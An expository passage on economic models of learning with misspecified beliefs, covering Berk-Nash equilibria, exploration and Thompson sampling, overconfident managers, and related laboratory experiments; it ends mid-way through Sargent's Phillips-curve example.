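When both treatments cure 60%, each theory is self-confirming. While theory 1 leads, she uses A. On average, six patients in ten are cured, each adding a point to the theory's lead, and the other four each take a point away. If the lead is $n$ points, the chance that theory 2 ever catches up is $(2/3)^n$, and after a tie either theory is equally likely to win. A theory that leads by five points therefore still has about a 7% chance of losing. Whichever theory wins, she becomes certain that one treatment cures 70% and the other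 30%. Her patients are no worse off, because the treatments are equally good.

The researcher's belief and choice form a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Despite the regime's name, this is not a self-confirming equilibrium as economists define it, because she expects A to cure 70% of patients and sees it cure 60%. After a thousand patients, luck could hardly explain the difference. But Bayes' rule only compares the theories she has, and theory 2 predicted 30%, so theory 1 keeps gaining probability.

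When both treatments cure 40% of patients, acting on either theory produces evidence against it. The researcher uses A because she believes theory 1, A does badly, and she switches to theory 2 and B, which does just as badly. In the long run she uses each treatment for half her patients. Even so, about a quarter of the time she is more than 95% sure of one theory or the other.

When A cures 60% of patients and B cures 40%, the data favor theory 1 whichever treatment she uses, so she ends up believing it whatever she believed at first. Theory 1 correctly implies that A is better, but she can also be led in this way to a theory that ranks the worse treatment higher. For example, suppose A cures 60% and B cures 55%, and one theory puts the rates at 90% and 10% while the other puts them at 50% and 60%. The second theory is closer to the truth about both treatments, so she ends up believing it,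 even though it wrongly implies that B is better.

### Giving some patients a treatment at random

Exploration seems the obvious remedy. Suppose she assigns a share $\varepsilon$ of her patients by tossing a coin and treats the rest as before. While theory 1 leads, a share $\varepsilon/2$ of all patients get B, so the drift is

$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)d_A+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,d_B$$

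If both treatments cure 60%, the drift is $0.17(1-\varepsilon)$, which is positive unless she randomises everyone. Results from the patients she assigns by coin toss support the two theories equally, while results from the rest keep confirming the theory she favours. Randomising more patients only slows this down. If she randomises all of them, the drift is zero and her belief wanders forever, like that of the learner who had to choose between two equally bad theories of a fair coin.

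Exploration can help when the neglected treatment is much better. Suppose that A cures 55% of patients and B cures 90%. Theory 1 is still self-confirming, because 55% is closer to 70% than to 30%, but believing it now means she cures 35 fewer patients in every hundred than she would with B. In units of $\ln\frac{7}{3}$, the drift is +0.1 while she uses A and −0.8 while she uses B. The average is zero when one patient in nine gets B, which happens when she randomises 2/9 of them. If she randomises more than that, the evidence counts against theory 1 on average and she eventually abandons it, but if she randomises less, she may keep believing it forever.

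A researcher who randomises only 10% can therefore have plenty of evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. Out of 1,000 patients, about 950 get A and 50 get B. Theory 1 gains a net 95 points from the patients on A and loses 40 from those on B. That leaves it 55 points ahead, so she puts the odds in its favour at about $10^{20}$ to 1. Yet her own records show that B cured about 45 of its 50 patients, or 90%, while A cured only 55%. Anybody who ignored both theories and compared the two cure rates would switch to B.

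She would also switch if she had the true theory on her list, because a true theory fits the data at least as well on average as a false one, whichever treatment she uses. Its KL divergence is zero for both treatments. Even with patients on A, it would gain an average of about 0.05 per patient over theory 1, because it predicts the 55% correctly.

A researcher who considers the true theory may still not come to believe it if a false theory predicts the same results for the treatment she uses. Suppose she also considers a theory on which A cures 55% and B 30%. Results from patients on A cannot distinguish this theory from the truth, so without exploration she might believe it forever. But each patient on B moves the log odds towards the truth by about 0.79 on average. If only one patient in a hundred gets B, the odds in favour of the truth typically grow by a factor of almost 3,000 after 1,000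 patients. So if one of her theories is true, she needs only to keep exploring at some fixed rate, however low. If all her theories are false, she may need to explore a great deal, and even that may not help.

### Prices that never settle

The self-defeating regime has the longest history of the three. Yaw Nyarko proved in 1991 that a seller with a mistaken model of demand can keep changing her price forever, although a seller whose model includes the truth settles on the best price. The seller who kept switching between prices of 2 and 10 comes from Esponda and Pouzo's version of his example.

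In the long run, she charges 10 one time in 36. The best line her model allows then predicts 33.3 sales at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, so she expects to earn 66.7 from either. The line is off by only 0.7 sales at the low price but by 4.7 at the high one, so she needs to charge the high price only rarely to balance what she learns from the low one. Her price never converges, but Esponda, Pouzo and Yuichi Yamamoto proved that the proportion of time she spends at each price does. They proved this by tracking how the mix of past choices affects belief and how belief affects the next choice.

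Dai and colleagues study a seller who considers two possible levels of demand and is wrong about how much sales fall when the price rises. She may cycle if she underestimates the effect of price, but cannot if she overestimates it.

For example, suppose the number of units she sells is 15 minus the price in euros, but she thinks each extra euro reduces sales by only half a unit. She believes demand at a price of zero is either 8 or 12 units. The low-demand theory recommends a price of 8 euros and the high-demand theory a price of 12. If she charges 12, she sells 3 units, where the low-demand theory predicted 2 and the high-demand theory 6, so she lowers her price. If she charges 8, she sells 7 units, where the theories predicted 4 and 8, so she raises it again.

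### Which equilibria last

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, worked out which choices a learner with a wrong model can settle on. They assume finite numbers of options and results. The learner may be short-sighted or patient, but the results she considers possible must be exactly those that are. Her initial belief must not give extremely little weight to the neighbourhood of any of her hypotheses, which is always true if she has a finite list of them.

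Suppose that she always picks option $a$, and take the hypotheses that best fit the results. If several tie, an ordinary Berk-Nash equilibrium has to be best under at least one belief over them. There are also two stricter kinds:

- $a$ is a *uniform* Berk-Nash equilibrium if, for each of these hypotheses, it is best under some belief confined to hypotheses that predict the same results from $a$.
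- It is a *uniformly strict* Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is the only best option under every belief over these hypotheses.

They proved that if a learner's choices settle on an option, it must be a uniform equilibrium. To show why an ordinary Berk-Nash equilibrium is not enough, they use the example of a seller who can charge any whole number from 3 to 7. Her customers value the product at anything from 3 to 7, with all values equally likely, but she thinks the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half of them buy. The first range predicts 37.5% and the second 62.5%, so they fit equally badly. A price of 5 is best if the range is 2 to 10, which makes it a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and the only one.

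She cannot keep the price at 5, though, because the two hypotheses are tied there and her belief wanders. Eventually a run of customers who do not buy convinces her that the range is 0 to 8, so she cuts the price to 4, where 75% of customers buy. The 2-to-10 hypothesis predicts exactly that rate, so she comes to believe it and raises the price back to 5.

A uniformly strict equilibrium does last if the learner starts close enough to it. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that the probability that she settles on the option can be made as close to 1 as desired by making her confident enough at the start in the best-fitting hypotheses. Only uniformly strict equilibria have this property. In the trial where both treatments cure 60% of patients, A and B both qualify. If theory 1 leads by 12 points, the chance that it ever loses its lead is below 1%.

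If a learner believes that her choices do not affect the results, she has a positive probability of ending up at each uniformly strict equilibrium, even if she starts far from it. This holds for any initial belief that rules out none of her hypotheses.

Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that chooses between producing one unit and two. A competitor sees the choice and usually does the opposite, but the firm thinks the competitor decides without seeing it. When the firm produces one unit, it earns 1.83 on average. The competitor is usually producing two, so the firm expects that making a second unit would oversupply the market and reduce its own earnings to 1.67. In fact, the competitor would usually cut back, and the firm would earn 2.33. Producing one unit and producing two are both uniformly strict equilibria, so the firm may settle on either.

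Without such a belief, a learner may have no chance of reaching an equilibrium. In another of their examples, a central bank would do best to peg its currency to the dollar, and would keep the peg if it were sure of the best-fitting hypotheses. But a bank that starts with a strong enough fear of speculative attacks floats its currency instead. While the currency floats, the bank learns nothing about how often speculators would attack a peg, so it never adopts one.

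### A small error with a large effect

Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii studied when beliefs, rather than choices, converge. Esponda and Pouzo explain that the trio's main results cover finite lists of hypotheses and learners who change their behaviour only gradually as they approach certainty. A belief is locally stable if a learner who starts close enough to it will probably converge to it. The data she collects while nearly certain may favour a different hypothesis from the one that fits best once she is certain, so checking the fit at certainty is not enough to show that a belief is locally stable.

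One of their examples, restated in medical terms, shows how little error this takes. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a full dose of a drug adds 20 or 60 percentage points to the recovery rate. Doses are expensive and she gives them only to learn, so she gives smaller doses as she becomes surer of the answer, and none once she is certain. Without the drug, 30% of patients recover, but she believes 29% do. The drug actually adds only 20 points.

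Suppose she is nearly certain that the drug is strong and gives 2% of a full dose, and 30.4% of patients recover. She expects 29.4% if the drug is weak and 30.2% if it is strong. The result fits the false hypothesis better because she credits the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. At a full dose, her error of one point would hardly matter. But she gives smaller doses as she grows more confident, and eventually the error is larger than the effect she is measuring. Frick and colleagues proved that such a learner always converges to the largest effect on her list, whatever the truth, and that an arbitrarily small error can be enough.

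They also proved a more reassuring result, which holds when a learner's behaviour always changes gradually with her beliefs. She can discard any hypothesis that fits the data worse than some rival whatever she does, reconsider which choices still make sense, and repeat. Her belief converges to the hypotheses that survive, so if only one survives, she must end up believing it.

### Picking a theory at random

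So far the researcher has explored at a fixed rate or not at all. With Thompson sampling, a method William Thompson proposed in 1933, she explores more when she is less certain. Before each patient, she picks a theory at random, in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, and uses the treatment that would be best if that theory were true. If she gives theory 1 a probability of 70%, she uses A for 70% of patients. The method works well when one of her theories is true. Many firms use similar algorithms to set prices or choose what to show their customers.

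Dai and colleagues proved that with two theories that recommend different options, Thompson sampling leads to the same three regimes. If each theory undermines itself, belief never settles, but the proportion of time it spends at each level does. If one theory fits better under both options, it wins. If each theory confirms itself, the learner eventually settles on one of them, and the probability that it is theory 1 depends on where she starts. Let $u(s)$ be that probability when the log odds in favour of theory 1 are $s$, and let $Z$ be the change that the next patient brings. Then

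$$u(s)=E[u(s+Z)\mid s]$$

with $u$ approaching 0 when she is nearly sure of theory 2 and 1 when she is nearly sure of theory 1. In words, her chance of ending up with theory 1 today equals the average of what it will be after the next patient.

For the trial in which A cures 55% and B cures 90%, solving this equation gives the chance that she ends up using the worse treatment forever:

| Initial probability of theory 1 | Follows the likelier theory | Thompson sampling |
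|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 5% |
| 70% | 26% | 13% |
| 98.6% | 67% | 56% |

Thompson sampling roughly halves the risk for a researcher who starts with an open mind, but does much less for one who is already confident. Once theory 1 has a probability above 8/9, fewer than one patient in nine gets B, and the probability of theory 1 starts to rise on average, which leads her to explore even less.

An appendix to the paper by Dai and colleagues also gives a shortcut, $-d_B/(d_A-d_B)$, for the probability of ending with theory 1. The formula actually gives the belief at which the drift changes sign, the 8/9 above. It cannot be the probability, because it leaves out the starting belief and would make theory 1 less likely to win the more strongly its own data supported it. Here it gives 89%, but the true probability starting from even odds is 5%.

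A learner should rarely waver forever among many theories. If the drifts between theories were random and equally likely to point either way, the chance that some mixture of $M$ theories could keep all of them in balance would be $2^{1-M}$, or 1 in 512 for ten theories. Without such a balance, the learner drops at least one theory and may keep dropping them until one or a few are left.

### Comparing a theory with its rivals

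All these learners choose from a fixed list, but real researchers sometimes replace a theory that fits badly. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, modelled a learner who does this. The learner uses one model at a time and switches to a rival if all the results so far are more probable under the rival by more than a set factor, such as ten.

Such a learner would soon abandon theory 1 in the trial where A cures 55% and B 90%. A rival that puts A at 55% and B at 30% would be ten times as good after about 50 patients on average. But it also recommends A, so she would carry on as before, now with no bad predictions to make her suspicious. If she starts a trial with this second model, the chance that any given rival ever looks ten times as good is at most one in ten. The model already predicts her data as well as any model can, so a rival can look better only by luck.

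Ba proved in general that a wrong model can survive against every possible rival if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that a learner who never switched models would reach with positive probability. A model survives if there is some chance that the learner ends up using it forever. For the model to survive, the learner must also start with a firm belief close to the one that holds in the equilibrium. If her initial belief is more spread out, some rival is certain to make her abandon the model.

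So comparing models gets rid of theories that fit badly, but does not give the researcher the observations she lacks. In Ba's stock market example, an extreme pessimist doesn't invest and so never learns that she is wrong, while an extreme optimist invests and gradually discovers her mistake.

A learner who considers only small changes to her model can be easier to fool, depending on which changes she allows. If she considers every nearby model, whatever its form, Ba found that a model can survive only if it could also survive against all rivals. If she adjusts only the model's numbers and keeps its form, a badly fitting model can last. The instructor who ignores regression to the mean could try other values for the effects of praise and criticism forever without finding any that fit better.

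Considering too many rival models is also risky. If their number is unlimited, some will fit chance patterns in the data, and a learner may abandon even a true model for one of them. Ba's results still hold if the learner compares only a limited number of models at a time and requires strong enough evidence before switching.

### When success decides which theories spread

People may also adopt a theory because those who use it do well. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, modelled generations of learners in which each generation learns from the data of the one before, and theories spread if they lead to better choices. They found that a false theory can persist against a rival that fits the data better, if the rival leads people to choose actions with worse results.

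Suppose that A cures 60% of patients and B cures 50%, and that every doctor believes theory 1 and uses A. A few doctors then adopt a rival theory, which predicts that A cures 60% and B cures 65%. The new theory fits everyone's data on A perfectly, but the doctors who adopt it switch to B and cure fewer patients. If other doctors copy whoever cures the most, the new theory dies out. Ba's learner would adopt the new theory and keep it, because it also fits the results from B better than theory 1 does. She would then have a more accurate theory but cure fewer patients than she did with A.

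A false theory can serve a learner better than knowing the truth only when she is dealing with other people, because they react to what she does. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, study populations in which people with different models meet to play games, can tell which model the other person uses, and pass on their own model if it does well. They show that a false model can spread among people whose model includes the truth. One such model resembles an illusion of control, because its users think the result depends only on their own choice.

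A market with two firms shows how this can work. They make the same product at no cost, and the price in euros is 12 minus their total output. If both understand the market, each produces 4 units and earns 16 euros. Now suppose one owner ignores her competitor. She believes the price falls by half a euro for each unit she makes, and uses her sales data to estimate only the starting price. Her competitor knows she thinks this way and makes less whenever she makes more, so her formula fits perfectly. She estimates that the price is 6 minus half her output, produces 6 units and earns 18 euros, while her competitor produces 3 and earns 9.

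Her advantage depends on her ability to learn. If demand grew so that the price was 24 minus total output, she would revise her estimate and produce 12 units, which is again the most profitable amount. Someone with a fixed false belief could not adjust. He and Libgober identify conditions under which a false model can displace the correct one only if it leaves its users something to learn.

The advantage also depends on who else is in the market. If every owner made the same mistake, each would produce 4.8 units and earn only about 11.5. He and Libgober show that a false model can instead become an advantage as it spreads. People who hold it may do worse than everyone else against every type of opponent while they are rare, but better on average once they are common, because they then learn mainly from meeting each other and draw more useful conclusions.

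## A manager who overrates her own ability

Unlike the firm owner who earned more because she ignored her competitor, a manager who overrates her own ability seldom gains from her mistake. Her results fall short of what she expects, and if she cannot believe that she is the reason, she has to blame something else, such as her team. She then changes how she treats the team, which can make the results worse. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) worked out where this process ends in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*.

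In their model, a manager's output in period $t$ is

$$q_t=Q(e_t,a,b)+\varepsilon_t$$

where $a$ is her ability, $b$ is an outside condition that she does not know, $e_t$ is the action she chooses and $\varepsilon_t$ is luck. She knows the function $Q$, uses Bayes' rule to learn about $b$, and picks whichever action she expects to produce the most. Her one mistake is to be certain that her ability is higher than it is. No result can change her mind about that, because she gives every other value of $a$ a probability of zero. Heidhues and colleagues consider this a realistic simplification, since many psychologists think people are extremely reluctant to lower their opinions of themselves.

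### Blaming the team

In a simple version of the model, average output is

$$a+b-\tfrac12(e-b)^2$$

Let $b$ be the skill of the manager's team and $e$ the amount of freedom she gives it. The best choice is $e=b$, so a more skilled team should have more freedom. The last term is her loss from giving too much or too little. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are both 1, but she is sure that $a$ is 1.3. Suppose also that she keeps each level of freedom long enough for luck to average out and for the latest results to outweigh all the earlier ones.

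She starts with the right opinion of her team and gives it the right amount of freedom. She expects an output of 2.3 and gets 2. To explain the shortfall, she looks for the value of $b$ that solves

$$1.3+b-\tfrac12(1-b)^2=2$$

and finds that it is about 0.74. She now thinks that the team is weaker than she had supposed and that she has been giving it too much freedom, so she cuts $e$ to 0.74. That should bring her 2.04. But the team did not need more control, and output falls to 1.96. She concludes that the team is weaker still.

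| Freedom she gives | Output she expects | Output she gets | Team skill she infers | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.96 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.67 | 1.97 | 1.94 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.63 (long run) | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

She stops when she gets what she expects. Let $x$ be the amount by which she underrates the team. She expects $1.3+(1-x)$ and gets $2-\frac12x^2$, and these are equal when

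$$x=0.3+\tfrac12x^2$$

which gives $x=1-\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.37.

If she could not have changed how much freedom she gave, she would have underrated the team by only 0.26, and her output would have stayed at 2. Being able to act on what she learned left her with a worse belief and lower output. Heidhues and colleagues call this self-defeating learning, and they proved that it happens in a wide class of problems whenever the manager starts at or near the best action.

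Her final belief is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and it is also self-confirming in the strict sense, because her results match her predictions exactly. Unlike the researcher with two wrong theories, she would find nothing suspicious in her records. Heidhues and colleagues show that even if she worked out from an unlimited record how much luck each result must have involved, the luck would have exactly the distribution she expected.

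If she gave the team its old freedom back, she would expect output to fall to 1.86, but it would rise to 2. From her average output at two levels of freedom, she could calculate both her own ability and the team's, provided she was willing to doubt herself. If she went back to $e=1$ for good and still insisted that her ability was 1.3, she would go on underrating the team by 0.26.

A lucky run of results would not correct her belief either. The medical researcher's final belief depended on her first few patients, but Heidhues and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, the manager's belief converges to the same wrong value with probability one. Their proof starts with the range of beliefs she might still hold in the long run. That range limits the actions she might take, and the results of those actions let her rule out the ends of the range. Repeating the argument leaves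 a single belief.

### Higher stakes, and the opposite mistake

In the equation for $x$, her error about the team equals the amount by which she overrates herself plus the output she loses by mistreating the team. Both make her results worse than she expects, and she blames the team for both.

This is why her error grows when the right decision matters more. Suppose the loss is $\frac{k}{2}(e-b)^2$, so that a larger $k$ means higher stakes:

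| Stakes ($k$) | Final error if she overrates herself by 0.3 | Final error if she underrates herself by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

When the stakes are higher, an overconfident manager has more reason to treat her team correctly, but she ends up treating it worse. Acting on her false belief does more damage, so she has more damage to explain.

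If she underrates herself, the lost output reduces her error about the team. Suppose she thinks her ability is 0.7. At first she does better than she expected, so she overrates the team by 0.37 and gives it too much freedom. Output falls, and she takes this as evidence that the team is worse than she thought. Her error drops to 0.24, rises to 0.27 and settles near 0.26. In the long run, it equals the amount by which she underrates herself minus the output she loses, so neither the error nor the loss can exceed 0.3.

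Overconfidence has no such limit. If each unit of mismatch between $e$ and $b$ reduced output by 0.9 units, a manager who overrated herself by 0.3 would end up misjudging her team by 3 and lose 2.7 units of output per period. One who underrated herself by 0.3 would misjudge her team by 0.16 and lose 0.14 units per period.

In this version of their model, Heidhues and colleagues assume that an extra unit of mismatch always reduces output by less than one unit. The squared loss violates this assumption once the mismatch exceeds 1. With $k=1$, a manager who overrated herself by more than 0.5 would be disappointed whatever she believed, so her opinion of the team would fall forever. The same could happen to a manager who overrated herself by only 0.3 if a run of bad luck pushed her error past 1.63.

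Overconfidence can also be harmless. Suppose output depends only on how hard she works and on the team's total ability, including her own. If she overrates herself by 0.3, she underrates her colleagues by 0.3, gets the total right and works exactly as hard as she should. Heidhues and colleagues proved that overconfidence is always harmless in the long run only in problems equivalent to this one. It does harm when the right action depends much more on the outside condition than on her ability, or depends on them in opposite ways. For example, she should delegate less if she is more able, but more if her team is.

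The paper cites, as informal evidence, what the management researchers Manzoni and Barsoux call the "set-up-to-fail syndrome". A boss who is disappointed in an employee supervises him more closely and gives him duller work. The employee loses motivation and does worse, so the boss's low opinion of him becomes partly true. In the model, however, the team is as good at the end as at the beginning.

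### Changing jobs

So far the manager has had to stay in her job. If she can leave, her overconfidence may lead her to give up a good position. At the end of the example she expects an output of 1.93, so she would take another job that offered the equivalent of 1.95, although without her overconfidence she would be producing 2 where she is. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that such a person will move from one task to the next, and that this could help her stay overconfident, since each move gives her something new to blame.

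In *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation*, Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2019) reach the opposite conclusion. Their learner can also move, but she gives some probability to every level of ability, including her true one. In their model, changing jobs corrects overconfidence, while underconfident people get trapped.

For example, suppose that a person's chance of success is the sum of her ability and the quality of her job, and that job quality is spread evenly between 0 and 0.3. An underconfident woman has an ability of 0.5 but is nearly sure that it is 0.3. Her job has a quality of 0.1, so she succeeds 60% of the time. She concludes that she has one of the best jobs there is, and expects to succeed only about 45% of the time in a new one. So she stays unless she is very patient, even though she would succeed 65% of the time in an average job. Like the participants in Rich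 and Gureckis's experiment who avoided every two-legged bee, she is content and has little reason to look further.

An overconfident manager has an ability of 0.3 but is nearly sure that it is 0.5. She has the best possible job and also succeeds 60% of the time, but she thinks the job is worse than average and leaves it. Sooner or later she spends a long time in a job with a quality below 0.2, where she succeeds less than half the time. No job could be bad enough to explain that if her ability were 0.5, so she has to lower her estimate of her ability.

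The two models differ on which mistake is worse mainly because they allow different remedies. Changing jobs teaches a person about herself only if she is willing to learn, and the manager in the 2018 model is not. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq agree that learning may be slow, because a person has to understand each new job before she can use it as evidence about herself.

They also show that a person may take credit for her successes and blame her failures on circumstances without wanting to flatter herself. She will do both if she applies Bayes' rule correctly but starts with too high an opinion of her ability. An observer who sees only this pattern cannot tell whether she reasons badly or began with a mistaken belief.

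### Guessing a number after an IQ test

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested the 2018 model on 171 people, mostly students at the University of Bonn. Participants took a ten-minute IQ test. A week later, without knowing their results, they made paid choices that revealed how highly they thought they ranked. Of the 171, 79 overrated themselves, 79 underrated themselves and 13 were right. Those who overrated themselves put their rank at the 61st percentile on average, when it was the 32nd.

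Participants then tried to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. They had four guesses, and after each of the first three the computer showed a payoff, with a little random noise, calculated as

$$20+0.8\,\big(28.6\,a+b-0.48\,|e-b|\big)$$

where $a$ is the participant's IQ rank on a scale from 0 to 1, $b$ is the hidden number and $e$ is her guess. Tables showed which combinations of rank and number would produce a given payoff. Someone who overrated her rank would see a disappointing payoff, conclude that the number was low, guess too low and get a worse payoff.

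Everyone played six rounds. In half of them, the payoff depended on the latest guess. In the other half, the computer always calculated it from the first guess, so participants learned nothing new from their later ones. If the model is right, overconfident people should go further astray only in the first kind of round.

As predicted, when the payoff depended on the latest guess, overconfident participants' fourth guesses were significantly further from the truth than their second. They missed the number by 1.2 more than in the other rounds. The extra feedback reduced underconfident participants' miss by 1.3. The 13 people who knew their rank found the number almost immediately.

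A second experiment makes it less likely that overconfident participants, who had mostly done badly on the IQ test, were just worse at using the tables. About 150 other people played the same game with a stranger's IQ rank in the formula instead of their own. Overconfidence now meant rating the stranger too highly, which is a poor indication of a participant's own score. People who overrated the stranger still missed the number by 4.1 on their last guess, compared with 5.3 for people who overrated themselves. So pride seems to make the error larger, but much of the error occurs without it.

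The results depart from the model in several ways. Most importantly, people did change their minds about their ability. Those who started out overconfident cut their average error about their rank from 29 percentile points to 17 by the end, although 61 of the 79 still overrated themselves. The share of all participants who judged their rank correctly rose from 8% to 25%.

Partly for this reason, the errors were smaller than expected. Across all participants, guesses moved only a little over half as far as the model predicted. According to the payoff formula, someone who overrates her rank by 10 percentile points should be about 1.9 too low on her second guess, and 5.5 too low if she could keep guessing forever. In the data, 10 extra points of overconfidence added about 1.0 to the error on the second guess and 0.7 on the fourth.

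The model also implies that repeated feedback should do the most harm to the most overconfident people, but Götte and Kozakiewicz found no sign of this. The limit on guesses may have hidden the effect, because nobody could guess below −10 and, under the formula, a typical overconfident participant would pass that limit by her fourth guess. Götte and Kozakiewicz also did not vary the penalty for a bad guess, so they did not test the prediction about higher stakes.

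In a later version of the paper, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022) add that people revised their beliefs more readily in the direction that flattered them. Participants who underrated themselves were more likely to discover the true rank than participants who underrated a stranger by a similar amount. Those who overrated themselves were less willing to lower their estimate than those who overrated a stranger.

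### Stubbornness or biased credit?

People might fail to learn because they never doubt their ability, or for other reasons. Galindo (2023), in *Learning with Misspecified Models*, compared several possible reasons in an experiment with 86 undergraduates at New York University. The students took six short quizzes on subjects such as mathematics and sport, and guessed whether their score on each was low, middling or high. For each subject they then chose 11 times among three gambles, and saw ten results after every choice. The chance of winning depended on the gamble, the quiz score and a hidden rate that was also low, middling or high. Whatever a student's score, the best gamble was the one that matched the hidden rate.

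Galindo set the odds so that some false beliefs would confirm themselves. Suppose a participant has a middling score but thinks it is high, and the hidden rate is middling too. If she picks the low gamble, she wins 45% of the time. A high scorer facing a low rate would also win 45% of the time, so the participant concludes that the rate is low and stays with the low gamble, even though the middling gamble would have won 65% of the time.

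Galindo simulated four kinds of learner and asked which of them each participant most resembled:

- One never doubts her score, like the manager in the 2018 model.
- One drops her belief about her score if a rival belief fits well enough, as in Ba's work on changing models.
- One gives her score too much credit for good results and blames the hidden rate too much for bad ones.
- One applies Bayes' rule without bias.

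Participants learned the hidden rate in 38% of cases, meaning that at least three of their last four choices matched it. In 17% they were stuck in a trap like the one above, and in the remaining 45% they had neither learned the rate nor settled into a trap. Learning was, if anything, more common where a trap existed, so the traps cannot be the main reason people failed.

Most participants behaved most like the learner who assigns credit unfairly. When results got worse, participants switched to lower gambles more than three times as sharply as the unbiased learner would have, but they hardly reacted when results improved. About a third of participants started with the right belief about a score and ended up overrating it, which a learner who never doubts her score would not do.

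This evidence is weaker than it looks. Galindo tuned the biased learner to match how the same participants reacted to good and bad results, which gave it an advantage over the stubborn and unbiased learners. Good and bad news together explained only about 4% of the variation in how people changed their choices. The evidence about beliefs is based on which table of odds each participant opened before choosing, and participants weren't paid for opening the right one.

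Some participants learned about a stranger's score instead of their own, knowing only the person's gender and whether he or she was American. They reacted to news in much the same way as those who learned about their own score. Götte and Kozakiewicz, however, found larger errors when people's own ability was at stake. Galindo suggests the similarity between the two groups may be a coincidence, because participants who had underrated a stranger seemed to overcorrect once they saw good results.

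Biased credit could be the source of the manager's overconfidence in the 2018 model, so the two explanations may be compatible. Heidhues and colleagues describe a version in which she starts with an open mind about her ability but sees an inflated measure of her contribution to the output. She gradually becomes overconfident and ends up with the same error about the outside condition as a manager who was overconfident from the start. But most of Galindo's participants did not settle down as that manager does, at least not within 11 choices.

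### Judging projects by the ones that went ahead

The manager would have to try something different to discover her mistake. Other people already have the data they need but misread them, because their own choices helped decide which cases they saw. For instance, a film studio may ask readers to judge new scripts. The readers know how earlier films did, but not how the rejected scripts would have done. If the studio tends to choose well, the readers will overestimate a new script's chance of success.

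Esponda and Vespa (2018) built a small version of this problem in *Endogenous sample selection*. In each of 100 rounds, a participant recommended either a risky project, which paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad, or a safe one, whose payoff she knew in advance. Two computers also made recommendations, and the majority decided. The risky project was good a quarter of the time, but participants did not know that, and they learned whether it was good only when it went ahead.

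For 66 participants, the computers always recommended the risky project when it was good, and each recommended it a third of the time when it was bad. A good project therefore went ahead however the participant voted. Her vote mattered only when the computers disagreed, which happened only when the project was bad, so she should never have recommended it.

A participant who simply counted how often the risky project turned out well would get a very different impression, and one that depended on her own votes. If she never recommended it, it would go ahead only when both computers backed it, and 75% of the projects she saw would be good. If she always recommended it, more bad projects would get through and the figure would fall to 37.5%, still well above the true 25%. Someone who took these figures at face value and did not mind risk would settle in between, believing that half of all risky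 projects were good and recommending one whenever the safe project paid less than 3. This loop limits itself, as underconfidence does, because the more often she recommends the risky project, the smaller the share of good ones she sees.

Only three of the 66 participants could correctly explain the best strategy at the end. On average, participants put the chance that the risky project was good at 48%. The true figure was 26% across their sessions and 56% among the projects that went ahead. Participants also said the project was good 45% of the time when their own vote decided the matter, but it was never good in those cases.

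Another 68 people played the same game with computers that recommended projects at random, so they saw a fair sample of projects. They put the chance at 31%, when it was actually 25%. The first group was not careless. Like the second group, it believed what it saw, but it did not see a fair sample.

Even so, participants who faced the informed computers did somewhat better than a person who counted every project equally. Among those whose choices had settled down, half stopped recommending the risky project at a safe payoff of about 2.4 or less. Esponda and Vespa had not expected this. They found that people reacted more strongly to a bad project when their own vote had let it through, and they estimate that the typical participant gave such rounds four to five times as much weight as others. But her vote decided only a third of the rounds, so the extra weight was not enough to correct her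 belief.

Participants also had little to gain from doing better, since someone who took the figures at face value would still earn about 94% as much as someone who played perfectly. But the correction was not difficult, because the screen listed every earlier round, with both computers' recommendations and the result of each risky project that had gone ahead. A participant who looked only at the rounds in which the computers had disagreed would have found that every risky project she had helped to approve was bad.

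## A government that estimates the price of lower unemployment

When a government changes its policy, people adjust, and their adjustment can hide the fact that the policy is based on a mistake. Thomas Sargent studied an example in his 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation*. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips had shown that British wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Many economists came to believe from such "Phillips curves" that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In the 1970s the United States had much higher inflation than before, and higher unemployment too. Sargent wanted to know whether officials could have brought this about by estimating the curve from the latest data and setting policy accordingly.

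The government in his model chooses a target for inflation, $x_t$, but cannot hit it exactly. Actual inflation $\pi_t$ and unemployment $U_t$ are

$$\pi_t=x_t+v_{2t},\qquad U_t=U^*-\theta(\pi_t-x_t)+v_{1t}$$

where $v_{1t}$ and $v_{2t}$ are independent shocks that average zero. The public knows how the government chooses its target, so it expects inflation of $x_t$. $U^*$ is the natural rate of unemployment, the average level when inflation surprises nobody. If prices rise faster than people expected when they agreed their wages, labour is cheap for a while and firms hire more. Inflation that everyone expected is already in the wages and has no effect.

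The government does not know that expectations matter. It believes that $U=c+s\pi$ plus noise, and estimates $c$ and $s$ by regression, which means finding the straight line with the smallest squared errors. It wants to keep the average of $U^2+\pi^2$ as low as possible. Given its line, the best target is

$$x=\frac{-sc}{1+s^2}$$

### Five per cent inflation for nothing

Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 5% and $\theta$ is 1. Inflation has averaged zero for years, and the government has estimated the line $U=5-\pi$. It sets an inflation target of 2.5%, expecting unemployment to fall to 2.5%. The public anticipates the higher inflation, so unemployment stays at 5%.

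The government's new data form a cloud of points around 2.5% inflation and 5% unemployment. Within the cloud, a month with one point more inflation still has about one point less unemployment, because the months differ only in how far inflation surprised people. So the government keeps its slope of −1 and concludes that the whole curve has shifted upwards. Unemployment now looks like a bigger problem, which makes more inflation seem worthwhile. If the government keeps each target for a long time and re-estimates its line from the new data alone, it goes through these stages:

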